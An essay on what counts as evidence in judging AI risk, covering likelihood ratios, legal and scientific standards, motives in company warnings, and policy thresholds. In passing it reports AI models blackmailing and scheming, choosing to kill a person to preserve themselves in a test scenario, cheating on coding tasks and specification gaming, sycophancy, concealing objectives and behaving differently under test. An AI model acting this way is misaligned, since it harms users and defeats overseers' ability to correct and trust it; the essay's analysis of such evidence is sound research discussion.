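# What counts as evidence in judgements about AI risk

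## What it means for something to count as evidence of AI risk

A judgement about AI risk is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm and how bad that harm would be. People who make these estimates disagree about both the answer and what counts as evidence for it. Some accept only scientific findings. Others think it fair to consider who profits from a claim, what the public fears, how investors bet, which political camp holds a view, or whether a conclusion conflicts with common sense.

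On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, published the prospectus for its first sale of shares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights an unusual warning in it. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern. The sale in November raised $81.3 billion, a record according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Anthropic gave the warning about its own products when it was about to ask the public for money, which raises the question of whether its interest in being believed bears on whether it is right.

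It isn't obvious whether giving the warning served Anthropic's interests. It might frighten off buyers, so Anthropic may have taken a risk by giving it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction can advertise how powerful the technology is. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out to CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that companies going public commonly list many risks, which would make the passage partly routine. To choose between these readings, we first need to know exactly what Anthropic would be right about.

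### Four claims under one name

The phrase "AI risk" covers at least four claims. Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to do harm. Anthropic's examples in its prospectus included malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that they also included the design of biological weapons. An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user wanted, from a system that people can still correct once they notice the problem. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2019 healthcare screening system that developers had trained to predict the cost of each patient's care. Black patients have unequal access to care, so less money is spent on them, and the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

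Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct or stop it, either temporarily or permanently. AI systems that nobody can stop could cause human extinction, but so could a person who uses AI to engineer a pandemic. Existential risk includes extinction and also any permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as survival under systems that people could never again overrule.

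Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support another. Hadshar's review covers a single route to catastrophe, in which AI systems are capable enough, have goals that conflict with ours, seek power to pursue them, and permanently disempower humanity. In 2023 the evidence for these steps was very uneven. Hadshar found it strong for specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective while missing its purpose. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to score the most points by driving in a circle, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. Researchers had collected more than 70 such examples. None had been catastrophic, and Hadshar knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power for its own goals.

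Nolan reports that Anthropic has since said in the prospectus that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. This is far more direct evidence about loss of control than the boat was, but it is almost useless for deciding whether a chatbot can help a criminal build a virus.

Evidence that makes one claim more likely does not always make a claim that depends on it more likely. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to a serious loss of control and thinks that, if it happened, there would be a 20% chance of extinction. The probability of extinction by that route is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. After a new finding, they raise the probability of loss of control to 20%, but all the added cases are brief episodes that engineers fix within a day. The probability of extinction is still 2%. The finding is good evidence for loss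 of control but no evidence for extinction, and a headline calling it evidence of "AI risk" would obscure that difference.

### Evidence as a shift in the odds

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing evidence is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bertrand Russell tended to think of it as sense data, the contents of one's present consciousness, while W. V. Quine took it to be the stimulation of the sensory receptors. For judging risk, it is more useful to ask how an observation changes the probability of a claim. *Rational Evidence*, a wiki entry by Yudkowsky, Vladimir_Nesov and Pace on an online forum for AI safety researchers, defines evidence as any observation whose likelihood depends on whether a hypothesis is true, and which therefore makes the hypothesis more or less probable than it was before.

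The likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the observation is no evidence either way. The rule for using it is shortest when one states probabilities as odds:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

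If 1 house in 20 on a street has damp walls, the odds that a particular house is damp are 1 to 19 before anyone inspects it. This is the prior, the probability we give a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. A surveyor then tests one house with a moisture meter, which reads high. Such meters read high in 90% of damp houses and 15% of dry ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.15, or 6. Multiplying the prior odds by 6 gives odds of 6 to 19, which is a probability of 6 in 25, or 24%. The reading is good evidence of damp, but the house is still probably dry. People often hear "there is evidence for it" as "it is likely", or hear "it is unlikely" as "there is no evidence for it".

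Suppose next that the surveyor also tested the bedroom and got a low reading, which happens in 10% of damp houses and 85% of dry ones. That ratio is about 0.12. If the two readings are independent, meaning that once we know whether the house is damp neither reading helps to predict the other, we may multiply the ratios. The result is about 0.7, and the probability of damp falls to 3.6%, lower than before the surveyor arrived. A neighbour who heard only about the kitchen would have said 24%. (Independence matters a good deal here. Five newspapers that repeat one company's statement are closer to one reading than to five.)

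The two rooms illustrate what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the requirement of total evidence, that anyone who applies probabilities to a real question must start from everything they know that bears on it. The neighbour's estimate was badly off even though every reading they heard about was true. Read strictly, the requirement forbids leaving out a company's profits or the public's fears if they shift the odds at all. Many such facts will have a ratio so close to 1 that ignoring them makes little difference. The requirement therefore leaves mostly questions of weight, meaning how far a consideration should move the judgement, and hardly any of admissibility, meaning whether one may use it at all.

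### Three standards of admission

Scientists and courts exclude some relevant information. In *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) considers why, using the example of a police commissioner who tells a friend in confidence that a certain man runs the city's crime. The friend would be foolish to insult the man, because the commissioner is much more likely to say this about a real crime boss than about anyone else. This high likelihood ratio makes the statement strong evidence by the probabilistic standard, but no court would imprison the man based on it, and no scientist would call it a finding.

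The scientific standard requires public and repeatable results. Yudkowsky describes science as generalisations that people can retest for themselves without trusting an authority. His claim to be wearing white socks as he writes does not meet this standard. A reader may well believe it, and he could testify to it in court, but the reader could not check it by experiment. The same is true of much of history. What we know of Alexander the Great, for example, depends on writers such as Plutarch. When a commenter asked whether this meant data on a single supernova were not science, Yudkowsky answered that the sighting is a historical fact, but the data are scientific evidence because astronomers use them to form generalisations about supernovae. The standard is strict in order to protect a pool of especially reliable beliefs, and he treats exactly how strict it should be as a practical choice.

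Applied to AI, this standard sorts the material in a particular way. A test that any laboratory can rerun on a model passes. A single incident inside a company resembles the supernova: useful for building a generalisation, but not repeatable itself. Human extinction could never be a repeatable finding. At most it could be a forecast from generalisations that people had tested, in the way that tomorrow's sunrise is. How much this leaves out depends on whose reasons one looks at. One AI safety researcher whom Hadshar interviewed put perhaps 60% of the weight on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples, and admitted to pulling the figures out of the air. (Hadshar interviewed six researchers and no sceptics, so this is a glimpse of how some worried people reason and no more.)

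Courts start from a definition very close to the probabilistic one. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and that fact matters to the case (Indiana University, *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence*). Any likelihood ratio other than exactly 1 meets the first condition. The second excludes much of what is loosely said about AI risk. For example, proof that criminals use chatbots for phishing is irrelevant to whether anyone can switch the chatbots off.

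The difference comes with the next step. A judge may exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403, which Indiana University's *Rule 403. Excluding Relevant Evidence* sets out, if certain dangers substantially outweigh its value as proof. The dangers include unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury and wasting time. The word "substantially" tilts the rule towards letting evidence in. Judges themselves work under looser limits: in the text that the U.S. Courts publish, Rule 104 frees a judge who is deciding what to admit from the rules of evidence, except those on privilege. The judge may look at what the jury may not, so the exclusion has to do with how jurors would handle the material. (Other legal systems draw the lines elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, notes that no approach to proof is common to all of them.)

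Carnap's requirement is the right rule for people who weigh evidence correctly, but when people predictably give a certain kind of fact too much weight, excluding it under Rule 403 can bring them closer to the truth. Suppose jurors think a claim is as likely as not, and then learn a lurid fact whose true likelihood ratio is 1.5. They should move from 50% to 60%. If the fact is so vivid that they treat the ratio as 10, they will move to 91%. If the judge had kept the fact from them, they would have stayed at 50%, which is wrong by ten points instead of thirty-one. So anyone who wants to exclude talk of motives or of public fear from judgements about AI needs some reason to think that people overrate it by a lot. Pointing out that it is weak evidence isn't enough, because people can simply give weak evidence a small weight.

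Yudkowsky's commissioner example suggests another reason to exclude evidence, which would apply even if jurors were perfect. He argues that if courts imprisoned people on a commissioner's word, the power would corrupt commissioners, and over time they would catch fewer real crime bosses and more innocent people. One commenter inferred that a statement is more believable when the speaker can't gain by making it. Another replied that speaking in court also carries risks, since a witness must explain how he knows what he claims and can be charged with perjury if he lies. Both points seem right, and together they mean that admitting a kind of evidence can change its likelihood ratio. If legislators began to write rules based on company warnings, any company that wanted those rules would have a reason to warn, and the warnings would be weaker evidence than they are now.

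### Motives as causes and motives as reasons for doubt

Suppose the surveyor now admits that the meter's battery was low, and that with a low battery it reads high in 60% of dry houses as well as in 90% of damp ones. The likelihood ratio of the kitchen reading drops from 6 to 1.5, and the probability of damp on that reading alone drops from 24% to about 7%. The low battery matters because it changes how far one should trust the meter. Evidence about how reliable a person, source or line of reasoning is is called higher-order evidence. First-order evidence is evidence about the danger itself, such as a test result or a fact about how companies build and deploy their systems. American trial procedure allows for higher-order evidence too, since Rule 104 also protects a party's right to put before the jury evidence on the "weight or credibility of other evidence".

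People in disputes about AI easily forget that higher-order evidence can discredit a reason for believing something without supporting the opposite belief. If the meter reads high in every house, its ratio is 1, and the estimate returns to its original 5% rather than falling to zero. Similarly, if a critic showed that Anthropic would have warned of catastrophe whatever it believed, that would remove one reason for thinking AI dangerous but give no reason for thinking it safe. If a company would have said its products were safe regardless, its assurance is not evidence that they are safe or that they are dangerous.

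A commercial fact can be both first-order and higher-order evidence of AI risk. It is first-order evidence if it would still matter had the company never said anything about risk. CBS News observed that the value of AI businesses, in Anthropic's case an expected trillion dollars or more, depends on the continued spread of the technology. David Hsu, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. If Hsu is right, the money is first-order evidence, because it might help bring about an accident or a loss of control even if Anthropic had said nothing about risk. The same money is higher-order evidence when someone uses it as a reason to discount Anthropic's warnings or reassurances.

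Both roles can appear in a single statement. After the shares began trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise responds to Hsu's first-order worry by denying that commercial pressure will make the systems more dangerous. But Amodei also has an interest in investors and regulators believing the promise, so the same pressure is a reason to give it less weight.

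Political facts can also be both first-order and higher-order evidence. In February 2026, Nolan reports, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to permit all lawful uses of its models by the government, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Such pressure on a developer to drop its limits is first-order evidence about misuse, because some harmful uses become more likely if it works. The dispute is also higher-order evidence about both sides, because a company in court against the government benefits from looking careful, and officials benefit from making its caution look like obstruction. In court, when evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, Rule 105 requires the judge, on request, to tell the jury to use it only for the permitted purpose. Someone judging AI risk may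 use the dispute for both purposes but has to keep them separate, because a reason to distrust Anthropic's account of the danger doesn't show how large the danger is.

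## Whether only scientific findings should count

Some people who write about AI think that only findings others can check should guide policy, which would exclude motives, politics and most abstract argument. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* plainly states this view. It appeared on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. A clarification from January 2026 defines "evidence" as the word is used in evidence-based policymaking, which excludes opinions, intuitions and anecdotes. Under this definition, a study need not pass peer review before publication, but its results should survive wide scrutiny and replication. This is close to the scientific standard that Yudkowsky described, except that it also limits what governments and donors may act on.

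The forum author also criticises the use of stories. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, is science fiction with forecasting models attached, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, argues largely through parables. In one of them, a king threatens to kill any alchemist who tries to turn lead into gold and fails, along with the alchemist's whole village, and many try anyway. The forum author took the gold to stand for a godlike AI, which nobody can make, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for making such an AI safe. The parable fits both readings equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer one. It can still alert readers to a possibility they had overlooked, but they have to find out some other way how probable that possibility is.

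The author also objects when people use evidence for one claim to support another. METR, which measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and forecasters have taken the trend as a sign of progress towards AI that can do any mental work. The author says the trend is no evidence at all about fields other than coding. That seems too strong, since success at coding is surely somewhat more likely if general progress is fast than if it is slow. One commenter similarly distinguished doubting the strength of evidence from denying that there is any.

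In *Evidence-based AI risk assessment for public policy*, Stadelmann, a professor of AI in Switzerland, thinks that most people who talk about AI risk argue from a worldview, meaning what they want or fear AI to be. Of the ten commonly cited risks he assesses, he finds existential risk "purely hypothetical", because he sees no plausible scientific path to the superhuman AI it depends on, and concludes that it must not drive current policy. But he doesn't hold his other assessments to the same standard. He suggests that people will cope with AI-made misinformation by shifting their trust to smaller, more local relationships, and he assumes that the effect on jobs will be manageable. These are reasonable guesses, but he bases advice to governments on them, and it is hard to see why policy may then not draw on more worrying forecasts too.

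### Six observations and two readings

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that present training methods give AIs preferences that nobody can predict and that will almost certainly not match ours, and that such AIs, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond that this theory should predict something about the systems we already have, though they agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for a live example of a hostile superintelligence. If the theory makes predictions only about future machines, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

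Yudkowsky and Soares do offer observations, in an online appendix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed. In a scenario Anthropic constructed, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. The chatbot Grok produced wildly antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, and some users of chatbots fell into delusion or killed themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think one would expect all this if AIs have alien drives, and would not expect it if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is distinctly human, pointing out that Hitler, for example, was a real person.

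Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of rival theory. Suppose we start with equal confidence in three theories: that AIs have alien drives, that they have human ones, and that making them nice is easy. Suppose also that the chance of seeing a list of incidents like this is 60% if the drives are alien, 80% if they are human and 10% if making AIs nice is easy. After seeing the list, our confidence in the three theories should be 40%, 53% and 7% respectively. On these invented numbers, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the list supports their theory of alien drives, which rises from 33% to 40%. Barnett and colleagues are right that the list supports the theory of human drives more, but wrong to add that it shows the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

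It may not matter much which of the two is right. When the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the effective altruism forum, one commenter called the word "alien" a red herring, because a single superintelligent human would also have preferences that the rest of us don't share and would be very dangerous. Barnett and colleagues are less worried. They note that the harmful behaviour is rare in both AIs and people, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour enhancing human intelligence. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar.

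Most AI behavior we observe is ordinary helpfulness. According to Barnett and colleagues, the alien-drives theory most naturally predicts that we would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and we rarely if ever do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly words reveal little about an AI's motives, because its developers trained it until it produced them. Barnett and colleagues think one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

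The analogy is less helpful than it looks. We dismiss the possibility that a coworker's cookies are poisoned because hardly any coworkers are poisoners. Bringing cookies doesn't change that prior, since a poisoner would bring them as readily as a generous person would. With AI, the prior itself is in dispute. Someone who starts at 30% and finds friendly behaviour uninformative should stay at 30%.

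The same reasoning applies to the broader complaint that there is no evidence for catastrophe. A lack of evidence leaves a theory's probability unchanged unless we would expect evidence by now if the theory were true. Suppose someone gives the alien-drives theory a 25% probability. They think that if it is false, there was still a 5% chance that researchers would have reported a plot by late 2025 because of a false alarm. If they think there was an 80% chance of catching a plot by then if the theory is true, finding none should lower its probability to under 7%. If they put that chance at only 10%, the probability should fall only to 24%. Another commenter on the forum took something like the second view, because the worrying behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable.

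The observation is also dated. Eleven months after the essay, Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that its models can conceal their objectives or behaviour. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that over 100 experts helped to produce, found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. This is far from a plot to kill everyone, but it makes good behaviour during a test weaker evidence of good motives than it used to be.

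The strongest support for the charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't say beforehand whether their figure was nearer to 80% or to 10%. Barnett and colleagues complain that the two never predicted that models this good at language would be easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had allowed for it all along. If a theory fits either outcome equally well, the one that happened doesn't support it. That doesn't refute the theory, though, and people who believe safety is easy would have the same problem if they treated every failure as a bug to fix in the next version.

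Barnett and colleagues base their optimism on observed cases. Engineers made cars and planes safer by releasing them, watching what went wrong and making adjustments, and OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares think the method fails once an AI could kill us, because we couldn't learn from a mistake that killed us. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period rather than a sharp transition. AIs in that period would resemble Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world.

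It would be a mistake to expect today's findings to settle what happens in that period. The evidence that sceptics demand will arrive in time to use if failures during the period are visible and fixable. But if AIs behave well then only because they aren't yet strong enough to win, the evidence will be misleading. Both sides therefore argue from analogy, which is worthwhile but does not produce findings. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave humans a love of ice cream that nobody could have foreseen. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can shape only the genome, while training adjusts every connection in the network. They argue that training is therefore more like raising a child, who reliably absorbs the values of the surrounding culture.

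Barnett and his co-authors also have money at stake. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs, and their essay opens with critics who say this work will destroy the world. Limits on AI development would probably hurt the company. Yudkowsky and Soares sell a book and work for a research institute funded by donations. These interests are a reason to check each side's choice of examples, but they don't affect how likely the six incidents were under either theory.

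### Probabilities that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments using forecasts of extinction to restrict what people may do. They argue that in a liberal democracy the state owes people a justification for such restrictions that reasonable people could not simply reject. They don't object to academics or companies making these forecasts.

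Narayanan and Kapoor find no such justification for any of the estimates in circulation. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no similar past events. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid that nobody has seen, because physics lets them extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best of its kind, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecasting specialist gave 0.38%.

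Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's track record is a poor guide to whom to trust on very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and there by less than a percentage point. With ε as the 1% floor, the gap between their average scores is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier rule, which penalises the square of the error. Chance variation in the scores is much larger, so telling the two apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a hundred million, and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule, or about a trillion.

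This is a strong argument against treating 3% as a measurement, but a much weaker one for any particular policy. Narayanan and Kapoor go on to say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their essay puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but someone could accept it and still think the danger is high. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, also finds little empirical evidence about catastrophe. He allows that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, and recommends that policymakers supplement probabilities with other ways of expressing uncertainty.

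### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that are useless or even harmful, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious damage.

Some of the delay comes from the state of the science. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so anyone who relied on those tests would have missed the problem until the public was using the models. The rest of the delay arises because developers hold the information. They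 often don't disclose what data they trained a model on or what went wrong during training, and they keep systems in-house that are more capable than the ones they sell. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 at that rate, so an outside laboratory can't afford to retrain such a model to see which decision caused which behaviour. The forum author's demand for replication is therefore hardest to meet for the systems that worry people most.

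The same author objects to the wording of the dilemma in the previous edition, which refers to "impending risk" while admitting that the evidence is limited. The objection is fair, because the evidence was supposed to show whether the risk is impending. The dilemma still holds, though, because it requires only that the risk might be real and might arrive fast. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a small example of such speed, reporting that cheating at school with AI went from negligible to widespread within a year.

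California faced the dilemma in September 2024, after its legislature passed SB 1047. As Fortune (2024) reported, the bill would have required developers of large AI systems to test them and take steps to limit any risks they found. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Governor of California, 2024), he agreed with Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but would not settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that it was "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence, because some of the world's leading AI experts had helped to write it. The experts' involvement is higher-order evidence rather than the first-order evidence Newsom had asked for.

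Newsom asked for a trajectory analysis, which projects measured trends forward, so his standard didn't require proof that AI had already killed people. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress came closer to demanding such proof when they urged him to veto the bill, writing in a letter that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), the governor sought analysis from a group that included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist. Li had publicly opposed the bill, and her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

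Li was also one of seventeen authors, led by Rishi Bommasani, of the 2024 essay *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They asked for a high standard of evidence about risks before governments adopt "highly committal policy". This leaves room for less committal rules. Their milestones were mostly for research: a classification of the ways AI could do harm, studies of how much risk AI adds to existing technology, a list of possible policies, and a plan for matching policies to conditions.

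### Who produces the findings

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, find these milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use. They note that a large database of AI risks already existed when the essay appeared, and ask what would count as a classification if that database did not. Their main objection is that existing findings are a biased sample of what there is to find, so a government that follows them closely will systematically neglect some problems.

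Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also study what they can easily measure. They can train a model to stop insulting an ethnic group and confirm that it has stopped, but it is harder to detect whether the model still associates the group with less flattering words. And there is no record of an unprecedented failure until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues say that those successes contributed to engineers neglecting the warnings.

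Scientific evidence also depends on who does the research. Most researchers come from a few countries and may overlook harms that depend on conditions elsewhere, such as caste in India. Many also work for companies that regulation would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by number of papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

If harm would probably have gone unmeasured or unpublished, its absence from the literature is weak evidence of safety. Evidence can also make the risk look greater than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who already believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Bengio and colleagues caution that some alarming behaviour in experiments may not occur in real use.

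Casper and colleagues place a passage from Lofgren's letter beside two older statements, black out the subjects, and invite readers to guess which is about AI. In one, a cancer doctor testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965 that "we should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In the other, Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The three are hard to tell apart. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company deny the urgency of the tobacco problem, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

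The precedents show that an industry can protect itself for decades by calling for more evidence. They tell us less about what such a call means when we hear one, because they are all cases in which the harm turned out to be real. To know how often a call for more evidence is a cover for harm, we would also need the cases in which the danger turned out to be imaginary, and those get less attention. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), which makes a popular version of the same argument, adds that the comparison is also limited because some leaders of AI companies talk openly about the dangers of their products. Hiscott suspects that this may also serve their interests, but the tobacco companies did not do it.

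Casper and colleagues found a more direct link to industry in the Bommasani essay. Five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed company ties, including a vice-presidency at Meta and co-founding roles at World Labs, Databricks and other AI firms. In October 2024 the essay gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without specifying which. The omission was bad practice and gave readers good reason to re-examine the essay more sceptically, but it doesn't show that asking for strong evidence before drastic rules is a mistake.

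Casper and colleagues also don't think only scientific findings should count. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to label nutrients is a process rule. They argue that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing information. The fifteen aims they list for such rules include making developers register their most capable models, report both internal and outside risk assessments, document how they would shut a system down, and report serious incidents, as well as protecting whistleblowers. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted fourteen of the fifteen at least in part, while the United States had adopted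 one, a government institute to study AI safety.

Requiring developers to file risk assessments would also change what they choose to find out. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down a product's dangers, because an opposing lawyer may read what they wrote to a jury. This gives an engineer who spots a fault a reason to keep quiet about it. If every developer had to file an assessment, and courts could compare it with competitors' assessments, a company that had been careless would look worse than one that had openly reported its risks.

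The paper considers two objections. The first is that fifteen sets of requirements would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are far less burdensome than bans, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding requirements. The second objection is that paperwork leads to heavier regulation later. They accept that this may happen, but only if the information persuades lawmakers, and they find it odd to protect a democracy from information. I find the second reply stronger, because the first shows that the largest companies could bear the burden but leaves open whether the documents would be worth it.

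The two camps have since moved closer on this point. In July 2025 the same seventeen authors and three more set out a fuller position, acknowledging that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose their safety practices, track harm after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They also noted that the meaning of "evidence" varies by field. Health policy relies on trials and observational data, for example, while economic policy also accepts theoretical forecasts. This time they listed company ties, including Li's to World Labs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of common ground among AI researchers, similarly calls on policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier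 developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

### The price of acting and the price of waiting

The idea that a mild rule needs less evidence than a drastic one is older than AI policy. Philosophers of science discuss it as inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

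Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same hypothesis may matter to several decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance would suit them all. For example, we'd want more assurance that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus if it is for children than if it is for animals. The same probability could inform both decisions.

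Suppose scientists tell a government that there is a 5% probability that a certain AI system will cause an accident costing $5 billion. The government can impose a rule that would prevent it. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, A the loss from acting wrongly, when the system was safe all along, and W the loss from waiting wrongly, when it was not. The expected loss is (1 − p) × A from acting and p × W from waiting, so acting pays when

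p > A ÷ (A + W)

A reporting rule that costs $50 million and would prevent $5 billion in damage is worth imposing if the probability of that damage is above 1%. A long halt to development that costs $4 billion and would prevent the same damage is worth imposing only if the probability is above 80%. At 5%, the government should impose the reporting rule and not the halt. The probability is the same in both decisions, so it would be a mistake to call the danger "proven" when deciding on the rule and "speculative" when deciding on the halt.

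The example assumes that the reporting rule always works, which favours the rule. If it would prevent only one such accident in ten, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%, and a 5% chance of an accident no longer justifies the rule, unless what the government learns from the reports is valuable in itself. Casper and colleagues call the downside of some process rules practically negligible, but a small downside can still outweigh a very small benefit.

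A government that reasons like this often doesn't need a precise probability, only to know which side of the threshold it is on. If a measure against extinction is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, the two medians from the forecasting tournament, 3% and 0.38%, are both high enough to justify it, and the disagreement between them doesn't matter. If the threshold is 1%, only the higher median justifies the measure, and the objections of Narayanan and Kapoor become serious.

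They also worry that as W grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so someone who counts extinction as almost infinitely bad can justify nearly any measure at nearly any probability. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. But a measure may itself raise the risk, as they expect restrictions on AI development to do. If they are right, larger stakes weaken the case for such restrictions.

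Scientists and decision-makers cannot divide their work as cleanly as Jeffrey proposed. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability. In 2000 Heather Douglas showed that scientists have to choose between kinds of error even earlier, before there is any probability to report. Her example was research on dioxins, which are toxic industrial by-products. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers on different occasions disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Calling doubtful slides cancerous makes them less likely to miss a real danger but raises more false alarms, so they have to decide which error to risk more.

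Evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous behaviour, sometimes cannot tell whether a model's output shows deception or confusion. An evaluator may count the doubtful cases as deception because deception would be so serious. If the government then sets a low threshold for acting because of that same seriousness, it is counted twice. An evaluator can prevent this by publishing the number of doubtful cases and the results under each interpretation, so that only the government decides how much weight the seriousness should have.

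## How a speaker's motives bear on what is said

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for and against it. People commit it when they conclude that AI must be safe because those who warn about it live on donations, or that AI must be dangerous because those who play down the danger own shares in AI companies.

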